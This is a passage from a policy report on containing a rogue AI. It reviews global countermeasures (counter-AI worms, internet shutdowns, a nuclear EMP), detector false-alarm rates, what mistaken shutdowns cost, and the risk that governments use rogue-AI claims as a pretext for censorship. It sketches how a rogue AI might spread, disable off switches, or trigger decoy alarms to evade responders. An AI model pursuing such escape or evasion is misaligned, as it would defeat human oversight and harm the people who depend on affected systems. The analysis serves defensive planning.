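All of these measures assume that responders know roughly where the system is. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures for cases where they don't. Each could have global reach, and the United States might conceivably take it alone and on short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or probably will, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He calls the analysis preliminary and finds severe problems with all three measures.

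#### Counter-AI tools

The most targeted option is to release software that spreads between machines to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system on infected machines and delete it.

Either tool would have to be good at breaking into computers and staying in them. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume the tools could do this, because a rogue AI that had spread so widely would already have shown that it is possible. Digital vermin would also have to adapt fast enough to compete with the AI. Ideally they would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find it and use it.

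A hunter/killer would have to be powerful enough to defeat an adaptable opponent and still remain under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible, since the restrictions that keep the tool safe could also make it lose. The tool would have one considerable advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it entire data centers while the rogue AI had to steal whatever it could.

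Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than his other two options, but they remain highly speculative. Other countries would also find them hard to distinguish from the rogue AI, since an American program searching for it on Brazilian servers would be breaking into those servers too. If that program got out of control, responders would have to contain it as well as the rogue AI.

#### A global internet shutdown

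Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

If the largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. A complete shutdown would probably also require the roughly 200,000 other autonomous systems to take part. For this to work, the US government would have to gain control of almost all the Tier 1 carriers simultaneously, but most of them are probably based outside the United States. The carriers would then have to stop traffic quickly, and automatic monitoring at other networks might detect the change and reverse it. The AI would also have to be unable to build fast connections through smaller and private networks, an assumption Vermeer particularly doubts.

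**The domain name system** is a directory that translates names, such as a website's address, into the numbers that machines use. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which makes this the easier target. But networks keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Vermeer also points out that the directory solves a problem for people, and that losing it might not hinder a capable AI much.

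**Physical connections.** Responders could disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables. The world has more than 1,500 active exchanges by one count, and more than 600 active or planned cables. A few sites carry a disproportionate share of traffic, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of it. The rest could continue over satellites, domestic lines and private networks. A fuller disconnection would need near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and would probably still only slow traffic.

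Another problem with all three ways is that they contain the AI without removing it. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organize that work without the internet. They would also have to deal with the failures that the shutdown had caused in finance, public safety and industrial control systems.

A national version might be more feasible. Vermeer notes that the American Tier 1 carriers might be able to isolate the United States from the rest of the world if they all withdrew their routes. Doing so would do nothing about copies of the AI already inside the country, so it makes sense mainly if the AI is still abroad.

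#### A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme measure would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse would induce high voltages in wires and circuits, which could damage the electronics an AI runs on. Equipment attached to long cables is the most vulnerable because longer wires pick up more energy.

Vermeer identifies four assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

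1. **The pulse would do enough damage.** This is highly uncertain, and nobody can find out without setting one off. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside about tenfold, and large data centers may well offer that sort of protection. The pulse might damage the electricity grid more than the computers.
2. **There would be enough weapons.** A detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They would also have to be staggered, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.
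3. **It would hurt the AI more than it hurt people.** If the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have destroyed the power and communications they needed to fight it.
4. **Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.** To them, the launches would look exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer concludes that all four are extremely unlikely to hold, especially if the pulse has to be global. If responders knew where the AI was, they could do far less harm by cutting power to a region or a group of data centers. Otherwise, the pulse would have to cover much of the planet. It is hard to think of a case where a pulse would be the best option, so a playbook could reasonably leave it out.

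#### Using them together

Vermeer suggests that the three options might work better in layers. Counter-AI tools would go first, a shutdown of the internet would then limit the AI's ability to spread, and a pulse would be the last resort. But the shutdown would also cut off any tool that travels over the internet and runs on distant data centers, so responders would have to be fairly sure that the tools had finished or failed before taking that step.

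His bleak findings apply to a country acting alone, at short notice and unprepared, because he chose the options on that basis. He expects that governments that had planned together could respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels, with less collateral damage than a single global action. Those responses would mostly be the ordinary measures he left out of his study, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to particular data centers. They would depend on finding the system before it had spread everywhere.

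## False alarms and the cost of mistaken containment

Responders who act within hours will sometimes stop a system that was never a threat. For a playbook, a false alarm is a containment action taken against a system that was not rogue or not dangerous. Three different mistakes fit that description:

- **No rogue system existed.** A faulty log makes an authorized security test look like an escape, and a cloud provider suspends a research laboratory's machines.
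- **Responders stopped the wrong system.** A rogue AI exists, but it has moved on. By the time a carrier blocks its old address, the cloud provider has given that address to a company that supplies software to hospitals.
- **The response was far larger than needed.** The rogue AI is running on three machines, and the operator closes the whole building.

Stopping the wrong system is arguably the worst of these mistakes. Innocent customers lose their service, the rogue AI keeps running, and responders may think they have dealt with it. An oversized response at least stops the threat. Better evidence would do little to prevent an oversized response if the operator can't switch off three machines without switching off the rest.

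### Why most alarms would be false

Engineers judge a detector by two error rates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines these for software that monitors a language model's output. The false alarm risk is the chance that the software flags a safe output, and the missed detection risk is the chance that it fails to flag an unsafe one. Setting the monitor to flag more output raises the first risk and lowers the second. Officials can't calculate the chance that an alarm is real from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how rare real cases are.

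Suppose, using invented figures, that the world has 10,000 serious AI incidents a year and that one of them is a real rogue AI. Even a detector that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms a year, so only about 1% of its alarms would be true.

If a second detector of the same quality makes mistakes independently of the first, it would wrongly confirm only 1% of the 100 false alarms a year, or about one. Responders would then have about one true alarm and one false alarm a year, so an alarm from both detectors would be true about half the time. Requiring both detectors to agree would also raise the chance of missing a real case from 1% to about 2%.

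The gain shrinks quickly if both detectors use the same logs. A corrupted log, or a backup job that looks like a model copying its weights, could trigger a false alarm in both at once.

| When the first detector is wrong, how often the second is wrong too | False alarms a year from both | Share of joint alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 1 | About 50% |
| 10% | 10 | About 9% |
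| 50% | 50 | About 2% |
| Always | 100 | About 1% |

Two detectors that share half their mistakes are hardly better than one. A company's network monitoring and a victim's records would probably be a better pair than two excellent AI monitors reading the same file.

Most real detectors are no better than the one in the example. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning about intrusion detection and finds that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100. Rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 9% of the alarms in the example would be true.

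*StepShield* (2026) tested detectors on AI agents, some of which were misbehaving. The best one caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were true, but that share depends on how common rogue cases are, and they made up 8.1% of the test. *StepShield* calls this a realistic rate, and it may be for a company monitoring its own badly behaved agents. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, the same detector would raise nearly 600 false alarms for every true one.

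### What a mistaken shutdown could cost

No government has shut down part of a cloud to contain an AI, so the best evidence on cost comes from accidents. The closest match to mistakenly isolating a group of data centers is probably the failure of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) region in Virginia on October 20, 2025. Parametrix, a monitoring and insurance company, estimated that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025). The most severe phase lasted a little over two and a half hours, followed by another seven and a half hours of patchier disruption.

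That is roughly $50 million to $65 million an hour. At the same rate, a 48-hour suspension of the whole region would cost about $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion. The real figure could be lower, because customers would move their work elsewhere, or higher, because many businesses can cope with one day of outage but not two. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some financial interest in high estimates.

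Insurers' own losses are a separate measure and even less certain. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated them at $38 million to $581 million for the AWS failure (Claims Journal, 2025). For the Microsoft 365 outage of November 12 to 14, 2026, CyberCube thought less than $100 million most likely, while the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, explains that such figures understate the harm because a policy pays only if it covers accidental failures at outside providers, and usually only after an outage has lasted 8 to 12 hours.

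Microsoft's own loss is different again. Ehsan (2026), in *We Let the World Down*, reports that the company expects to lose more than $200 million in revenue. The broadest estimate, in CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026), is that the outages of November 2026 together cost the United States over $6 billion, but that includes disruption to air travel and banking as well as email. (The CrowdStrike software failure of July 2024 cost about $5.4 billion, according to IT Pro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.)

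A much smaller mistake can still be expensive for one company. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites an estimate that downtime costs a very large firm about $900,000 an hour. If suspending a few machines stopped such a firm's main service for 48 hours, it would lose about $43 million. The estimate is from Splunk, which sells software tools for preventing outages. It appears to come from a survey of 2,000 executives described in Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), so it depends on what the executives believed their outages had cost.

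#### Cutting off a country

Estimates of the cost of national internet shutdowns vary so much that they are hard to use. *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026), from the VPN review site Top10VPN, counts 212 deliberate restrictions in 28 countries, lasting 120,095 hours in total. Less than half of those hours were full blackouts. The rest were mostly social media blocks or deliberate slowdowns, so the $19.7 billion total does not measure the cost of disconnecting a network.

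The report uses a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks that combines the size of a country's digital economy, the length of the restriction and the number of people affected. We Are Tech Africa's *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025* notes that a ban on one platform counts as affecting every internet user, including people who never used that platform. This can produce odd results. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that, in the 2024 edition, Pakistan's long block on X cost an estimated $1.34 billion, while 864 hours of internet shutdown in Balochistan cost $11.8 million. Even though the X block lasted far longer and Balochistan is poor and thinly populated, it is hard to believe that losing one social network did over 100 times as much damage.

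The Internet Society's *NetLoss Calculator Methodology* (2025) criticizes simple estimates because shutdowns don't happen at random. Governments often order them during unrest, when the economy is already suffering, so the calculator is meant to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the unrest statistically. The Internet Society puts the cost of a one-day shutdown in Italy at close to $5 million. That seems far too low to plan with, since Italy produces more than $6 billion of goods and services a day, and Parametrix's estimate for about ten hours of disruption in a single AWS region is at least 100 times the Internet Society's figure.

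An official estimating the cost of cutting a national network would do better to list what would stop working than to use a figure from either calculator.

### Hospitals, payments and AI services

An insurer's estimate of business losses would leave out some of the worst harm, such as a delayed operation or an unanswered emergency call. During the Microsoft outage, hospitals, sheriff's offices, courts and state agencies were without email for more than 12 hours, according to *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* (Sellers, 2026). A hospital can usually manage without email for a day, but it would be in much more trouble if the suspended machines held patients' records or ran ambulance dispatch.

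Google's London outage in October 2026 is a closer example of what could happen if someone cut power to the wrong building. An underground cable fault cut the main power to one data center, and misconfigured controls prolonged the failure. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports about six hours of trouble for services used by banks, courts and hospitals. Customers of the financial company Revolut had problems with card payments and cash withdrawals (Reuters, *Google Cloud services down in UK; banks, public sector report issues*, 2026). Google divides the region into three zones so that a fault in one wouldn't have to stop the others, but many customers evidently depended on that one building.

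Mistaken containment could also harm businesses that rely on AI. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and urges organizations to prepare for one. A company that has replaced a manual process with AI agents may no longer have staff who can do the work by hand. It can switch to another developer's model if it has tested one, but if a government has withdrawn several models at once, affected companies will all be trying to switch to the few that remain.

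Responders need these services too. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by the Microsoft outage, which also hit Teams, which many companies use for meetings and messages. An official who wrongly shut down a large cloud region might have trouble reaching the developer who could explain the mistake. A playbook should therefore include at least one means of communication that doesn't run on any cloud responders might suspend.

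### What a false alarm does to the next response

Engineers who see many false alarms stop treating alarms as emergencies. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to dangerous behavior by AI models already in use, calls this "alert fatigue". In the example above, a duty manager who received alarms from a single detector would get about two a week and might wait a year for a real one, by which time the manager would probably be dismissing alarms within seconds.

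Governments would learn a similar lesson. A minister who shut down a hospital's software over a false alarm would have to explain it to Parliament, and the next minister would remember that. The effect could be worse across borders. If Singapore suspended a local company's machines at Washington's request and the report turned out to be wrong, Singapore's officials would reasonably ask for much more proof next time, and might take a day to examine it.

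A shutdown also creates openings for ordinary criminals. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that phishing emails exploiting the November outage appeared within about a day. Sellers also worries that staff who lose their usual tools will improvise. If they move confidential files to personal accounts to keep working, the files may stay there long after the service returns.

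Hostile parties could also set off an alarm on purpose. Someone who wanted a competitor offline could break into its rented machines and use them to attack several unconnected companies. The victims' reports would be true, and a provider following the playbook would be right to suspend the machines. A government could do the same on a larger scale, hoping its rival would isolate its own data centers during a crisis. An adversarial AI might raise alarms in one country to keep responders busy while it copied itself in another.

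Two independent detectors are unlikely to both raise a false alarm by accident, but an attacker who knows what they look for can fool them both. Keeping the exact thresholds secret would make this harder, but cloud providers then couldn't see what they were agreeing to, which weakens the argument that they consented in advance. It seems better to publish the rules, authenticate everyone who can report an incident, and limit how much any one alarm can shut down.

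### The warning of October 1960

On October 5, 1960, a new American radar station in Greenland reported what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack, but the radar had detected the rising moon. Officers at the air defense headquarters doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York and the Soviet Union seemed unlikely to start a nuclear war while he was there. *Man and Machine* (2013) cites the incident as a case where people were still involved in the decision and used common sense, and warns that this might not always happen as machines make more decisions.

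The officers had more than common sense to go on. Khrushchev's whereabouts were evidence independent of the radar, and the officers understood their opponent well enough to know what an attack would probably look like. Responders to a rogue AI may have neither advantage. Nobody knows how a rogue AI would normally behave, and there is no leader whose whereabouts would make an attack implausible.

The stakes also differed. In 1960 the possible response was a nuclear strike, which nobody could undo, so doubt was clearly safer. Suspending a few machines is easy to undo, so an official who doubts a warning can do more harm than one who believes it too readily. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, were wrong to let the test continue in June 2026. The 1960 warning is a reason to keep people in charge of severe measures, but a much weaker reason to let them overrule mild ones.

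Evidence from past false alarms is also biased, because people who doubted a false warning look wise afterwards even though they might have doubted a real one.

### When missing a real event is worse

Supporters of early action can accept all of this and still argue that false alarms are the lesser danger, because outages end and a rogue AI that has entrenched itself might never go away. While Microsoft's services were still coming back, the economist Kevin Sylwester said he doubted that anyone would see a "blip" in the economic data six months later, provided the outage was an isolated event (SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026)). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the capacity for rapid emergency shutdowns, and notes that shutting down an AI is technically fairly straightforward while it is still confined to data centers.

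The invented figures give this argument some support. Suppose the one real event would do $1 trillion of harm and containment has an even chance of stopping it. Acting on every alarm from one detector would avert about $495 billion of expected harm a year, and acting only when two independent detectors agree would avert about $490 billion. The cost of all those actions depends on how large each one is:

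| Cost of each action | Yearly cost of acting on every alarm from one detector | Yearly cost of acting only when both agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $43 million (one large firm's service) | $4.3 billion | $85 million |
| $3 billion (a cloud region for 48 hours) | About $300 billion | $6 billion |
| $10 billion (several groups of data centers) | About $1 trillion | $20 billion |

Shutting down a cloud region about 100 times a year for nothing to catch the one real case would not work in practice, even though these numbers would justify it. Customers would leave a region that shut down twice a week, and its operators would stop obeying shutdown orders long before the real one arrived. Enough false alarms will therefore cause missed events, so the two risks are not separate.

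Waiting for the second detector also takes time. If the delay cut the chance of successful containment from 50% to 40%, acting on joint alarms would avert only about $392 billion. Acting on the first alarm would then be better for the $43 million action, but waiting would still be much better for the two larger ones. So the danger of missing a real event justifies acting on weak evidence only when the action is small.

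### Limiting the damage

*Deployment Corrections* recommends staging responses in this way. It also suggests recording every false alarm and miss, and using the record to adjust the detectors. That record might be the most valuable part of an international playbook, since it would gradually replace invented figures with real ones. However, companies would have to share their false alarms with each other, and most are reluctant to disclose their mistakes.

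Staging works only if a mild order can't turn into a severe one by accident. In February 2026, the network company Cloudflare ran a cleanup job meant to withdraw unused blocks of internet addresses. According to Haranas, the software treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers stopped it. A carrier blocking a rogue AI's addresses could make a similar error. Cloudflare has since promised better checks for unusually widespread changes. Carriers in a playbook could require a second person's approval for any order that affects more than a set number of addresses.

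The Cloudflare case also shows that reversal can be slower than expected. Engineers can restore a route in minutes, but this outage lasted six hours. Microsoft did not restore its last regions until two days after its outage began. Neither company had any reason to delay. A measure should therefore count as reversible only if the operator has practiced reversing it and knows how long that takes.

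Rehearsals would help prevent alert fatigue and could reveal which hospitals and payment systems depend on a given building. Some should involve a false alarm, so that officials practice calling off a response as well as starting one. Rehearsals would need to be clearly labeled as drills, because an unannounced one that looked real would add to the fatigue.

Compensation is the least certain remedy. Cloud contracts usually give customers credits when a service falls below a promised level, and Microsoft has said it will pay them for November, without giving an amount. These credits usually cover part of the bill for the service, not the customer's lost business. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, found that contracts and insurance give little relief after a widespread outage, and that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better terms. After a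 containment order, a provider could also argue that it owed nothing because it was obeying the government, and an insurer might argue that a deliberate suspension was not a system failure.

The governments that adopt a playbook could instead pay into a common fund. The fund might pay a fixed amount per day for each wrongly suspended machine, without requiring proof of loss, and consider larger claims later. Hospitals and small suppliers would get some money quickly, and providers would have less reason to resist a 48-hour suspension. Governments would also cover part of the losses their mistakes cause, including losses to foreigners. The fund would need to refuse claims from anyone who provoked the alarm, and it could not compensate a patient who died while a hospital's systems were down.

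## Emergency powers as a pretext for shutdowns and censorship

Most false alarms would be honest mistakes. But a government could also announce a rogue AI that it knew did not exist, because it wanted to cut off its own citizens or punish a company. The argument that a playbook would make this easier has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments already cut internet access and say that security requires it.
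2. Outsiders would struggle to check a claim that a rogue AI was loose.
3. An agreed international plan would make such a claim look respectable.
4. A plan would therefore make abuse easier.

### How often governments cut access

The newest count comes from Access Now, a digital rights organization that records shutdowns with a coalition of more than 366 members. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20 and Russia 19, and no other country had more than 11.

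| What was happening | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Reasons that authorities gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 | National security in Iran, defense against drones in Russia |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | National security or public safety, if they gave any |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Precaution, in some cases |
| School exams | 11 | 6 | Preventing cheating |

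The categories overlap, since six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. They also describe the circumstances of a shutdown, which may differ from the official reason given for it.

The total depends heavily on the counting rules. Access Now combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts. It counts a series of cuts during one exam period as a single shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns included 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. It also counts blocks on single platforms, including TikTok's 14 hours offline in the United States in January 2025. Parties outside the affected country caused another 18 shutdowns, some through airstrikes or hacking. Partner groups report hundreds or thousands of disruptions in Russia that Access Now has not yet verified.

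The Internet Society uses a different method and counts far fewer shutdowns. Its *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* lists 916 over seven years, about as many as Access Now published for the last three. Both counts support the first premise, but neither measures how often governments lied about their reasons.

### Two disputed justifications

Since May 2025, Russian authorities have repeatedly cut mobile internet, mostly citing Ukrainian drones. Rosson and Anthonio dispute this explanation because drones don't strictly need mobile internet and many cuts happened where there were no drone attacks. They cite a count by the news outlet The Insider, which found no attacks in 26 of the regions affected in May and June.

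This evidence does not settle the question. A drone that can fly without a mobile network can still use one, and officials may take precautions against an attack that never comes. Some of the cuts coincided with Victory Day celebrations and visits by President Putin, which fits both a fear of drones and a wish to control information. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge a claim that an AI had gone rogue, because a drone attack leaves visible damage and a rogue AI might not.

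Senegal's government suspended mobile internet in June 2023, when protests followed the conviction of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko, and again on July 31, when it arrested him and dissolved his party. The government said it was stopping "hateful and subversive messages" and had intelligence that people were using social media to organize violence, but a court rejected this justification.

Olatayo's *A Review of L'Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l'Information* explains why the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS found both shutdowns unlawful in May 2025. No Senegalese law clearly authorized a blanket suspension. The government described dangerous messages in general terms but gave no specific examples or analysis of the risk. It also did not show that it had considered milder steps, such as removing particular posts or restricting particular accounts.

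The ruling came almost two years after the first shutdown. According to The Gambia Journal, the court awarded the two applicants a total of 750,000 CFA francs, or about €1,140. Such a small, late award would hardly deter a government that expected a shutdown to help it stay in power.

### Checking a claim about a rogue AI

A claim about a rogue AI would be harder for the public to check than a claim that students in Iraq are taking exams, because the evidence would be in logs that only a company or a security agency holds. The closest example in Access Now's record is probably Iran's near-complete blackout of June 16 to 21, 2025, which a government spokesperson called a response to Israeli cyberattacks. The two countries were at war, so attacks were plausible, but ordinary Iranians could not judge whether stopping them required shutting down the internet nationwide.

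A claim about a closed model is easier to check because the developer can compare the files. But no developer could contradict a government that blamed an unnamed system built on published weights, so a government looking for a pretext would blame that kind of system. The second premise is therefore strong for claims about models with published weights and weaker for claims about closed models.

### Powers that governments already have

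Governments can already cut communications without a playbook. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, is a treaty that binds almost every country. Article 34 lets a state cut off private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous to the security of the State" or contrary to its laws, public order or decency, provided it follows its own law. Article 35 lets a state suspend international service entirely if it immediately notifies the other members. Neither article sets a standard of evidence or a time limit, and under Article 36 states accept no responsibility to users for damages.

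Human rights law limits emergency powers. Internet Society (2026) notes that in 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruptions that violate that law. This wording leaves open that some disruptions may be lawful.

In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. The president may do the same to wire communications only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, and that power ends no later than six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress decides. Congress wrote the section long before the internet, so its reach is uncertain. A president could arguably call a rogue AI a national emergency and shut down mobile networks, but would have to call it a threat of war to shut down fiber cables.

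India has more detailed rules. Under its 2024 regulations, a senior home affairs official may suspend telecommunications in a public emergency or for public safety. The order must give reasons, name the area and last no more than 15 days. The government must publish it, and a committee of senior officials must review it within five days. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that indefinite suspensions were unlawful and that the government must publish its suspension orders.

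India's 65 shutdowns in 2025 were its fewest since 2017 but still the second most in the world. The rules may have helped reduce the number, though other causes are possible. Publication also makes shutdowns easier to count, so India may look worse than countries that hide theirs.

### What a playbook would add

A playbook would give governments little new excuse for a shutdown, because "security of the State" already covers a rogue AI. It might not make shutdowns much more respectable either, because a government that doesn't admit to a shutdown has little use for an international justification. Authorities acknowledged only 33% of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025 (Rosson and Anthonio make an exception for India, where the law requires publication).

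The third premise is more convincing for governments that care what courts and allies think. Senegal lost partly because it had no specific law. A law passed to carry out a playbook would have answered that objection, although Senegal would still have needed evidence and a reason for not using milder measures. Governments can also use laws written for one danger for other purposes. In March 2025, Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days under a national security law that the government had presented as a way to fight terrorism and cybercrime. The stated reasons were misinformation and pornography.

 

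A playbook would give officials staff who had rehearsed a disconnection and tested contacts at every carrier. These preparations would also make an abusive shutdown faster.

An international playbook would also extend a government's reach to foreign companies. A government that controls an AI developer could have it falsely report that its model has escaped to foreign servers that host an opposition news site. If an authenticated report from a developer is enough for a 48-hour suspension, the site could be offline on election day. In January 2025, Belarus began restricting platforms the day before its presidential vote and stopped once the election commission had declared the winner. A 48-hour limit protects cloud customers reasonably well, but 70.8% of the shutdowns in the Internet Society's data lasted a day or less, so the limit would have allowed most of them.

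### The Commerce Department's order

Security powers can also put pressure on companies. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a serious purpose. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, some of which Amazon researchers had bypassed.

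Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) supports the view that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

The specific evidence looks weaker. Anthropic's later tests supported its initial view that other models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could also reproduce the one working exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

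The government did not publish the order, and Kessler said it needed no review by other departments, so outsiders had little to check. Mayer Brown points out that three earlier opinions from his bureau had treated remote access to software as outside export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. These accounts do not prove this, but the department could have answered the speculation by publishing its reasons.

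The order also gave the government leverage. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose it. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew his bureau had tools to use if they ignored the government's voluntary process for releasing models.

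A government can reasonably want developers to cooperate. But a company in Anthropic's position might hesitate to dispute a finding that its model had gone rogue, even with good evidence that the finding was wrong.

### The Pentagon's designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over the military. His concern was reasonable, since commanders need to know that a system will work when they give a lawful order. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

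On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, although the Pentagon could have bought another company's model instead. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to separate court cases.

| | California | Washington, DC |
| --- | --- | --- |
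| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Court blocked the designation on March 26 | Court refused to pause the designation on April 8 |
| Later ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Main reason | Retaliation for criticism, with no good evidence of a sabotage risk | Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that a four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale, and that officials wrote it after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in military use. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Days before the ban, Hegseth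 had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. MeriTalk reports that in April they weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. At the May hearing, one judge called the designation "a spectacular overreach", but another said the AI the Pentagon would need in three months would be totally different from its current AI, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports the September decision and the company's request for a rehearing. The decision still stood in mid-November, according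 to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but even after months of written argument, the two courts disagreed about whether one American company was a real security risk. A Singaporean official who had only hours to decide whether to trust a similar American claim would be in a much worse position to judge it.

### Whether written limits would restrain governments

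Supporters of a playbook can reply that governments already improvise, and that written limits would restrain them more. The two American cases partly support this. The supply-chain statute set conditions and procedures, so Judge Lin could check the government's conduct against them, and the government admitted procedural errors. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter and lifted its order after 18 days, which left much less to challenge.

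But the Washington court also applied a written statute, and it upheld the designation. Written limits depend on judges willing to enforce them, and some countries have no independent judges. India's experience suggests that rules may make shutdowns more visible without making them rare.

Much would depend on the drafting:

| Part of the plan | Version that would restrain a government | Version that would help it invent a pretext |
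| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A closed model's weights on a machine where its developer did not put them | Any AI system that pursues an unintended goal, as in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Evidence | Confirmation from a party that the government doesn't control | The government's own statement, or one from a developer it controls |
| Target | Listed machines, accounts and addresses | Messaging apps, social networks or whole regions |
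| Reasons | Written before the order and sent to the company and a foreign participant | A secret letter, or a memo written afterwards |
| Lifting the order | Depends only on whether the threat is gone | Depends on unrelated concessions from the company |
| Older powers | The government may not use them to avoid the plan's limits | The government may choose whichever power has fewer conditions |

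The rule on older powers would be the hardest to agree on, because states would give up some of the freedom they have under the ITU's constitution. Without the rule, a government could turn to section 706 or a national equivalent whenever the playbook's conditions were inconvenient. One possible penalty for breaking the rule is that foreign cloud providers and carriers would stop acting on that government's reports. Expiry dates and later reviews would also help, but they couldn't undo the effects of an internet shutdown on election day.

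Limiting suspensions to listed machines is probably the most useful protection. A government could still attack an opposition website, but it could not use the plan to cut off a city's internet access. The limit would also avoid a conflict with countries that want to outlaw shutdowns, such as Bangladesh, whose government has proposed a law against cutting internet access "under any circumstance". Leaving national networks out of the pre-authorized measures would weaken the plan only slightly, since Vermeer doubts that even a global internet shutdown would stop a rogue AI.

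## Proportionality, expiry dates and review

An order that covers only listed machines can still last for months, and one of those machines may hold a hospital's records. A playbook needs three more safeguards:

- **Proportionality** limits what officials may do. A measure must do no more harm than the threat justifies, and officials may use it only if no milder one would work.
- **A sunset clause** limits how long they may do it. An order or a power ends on a set date unless someone renews it.
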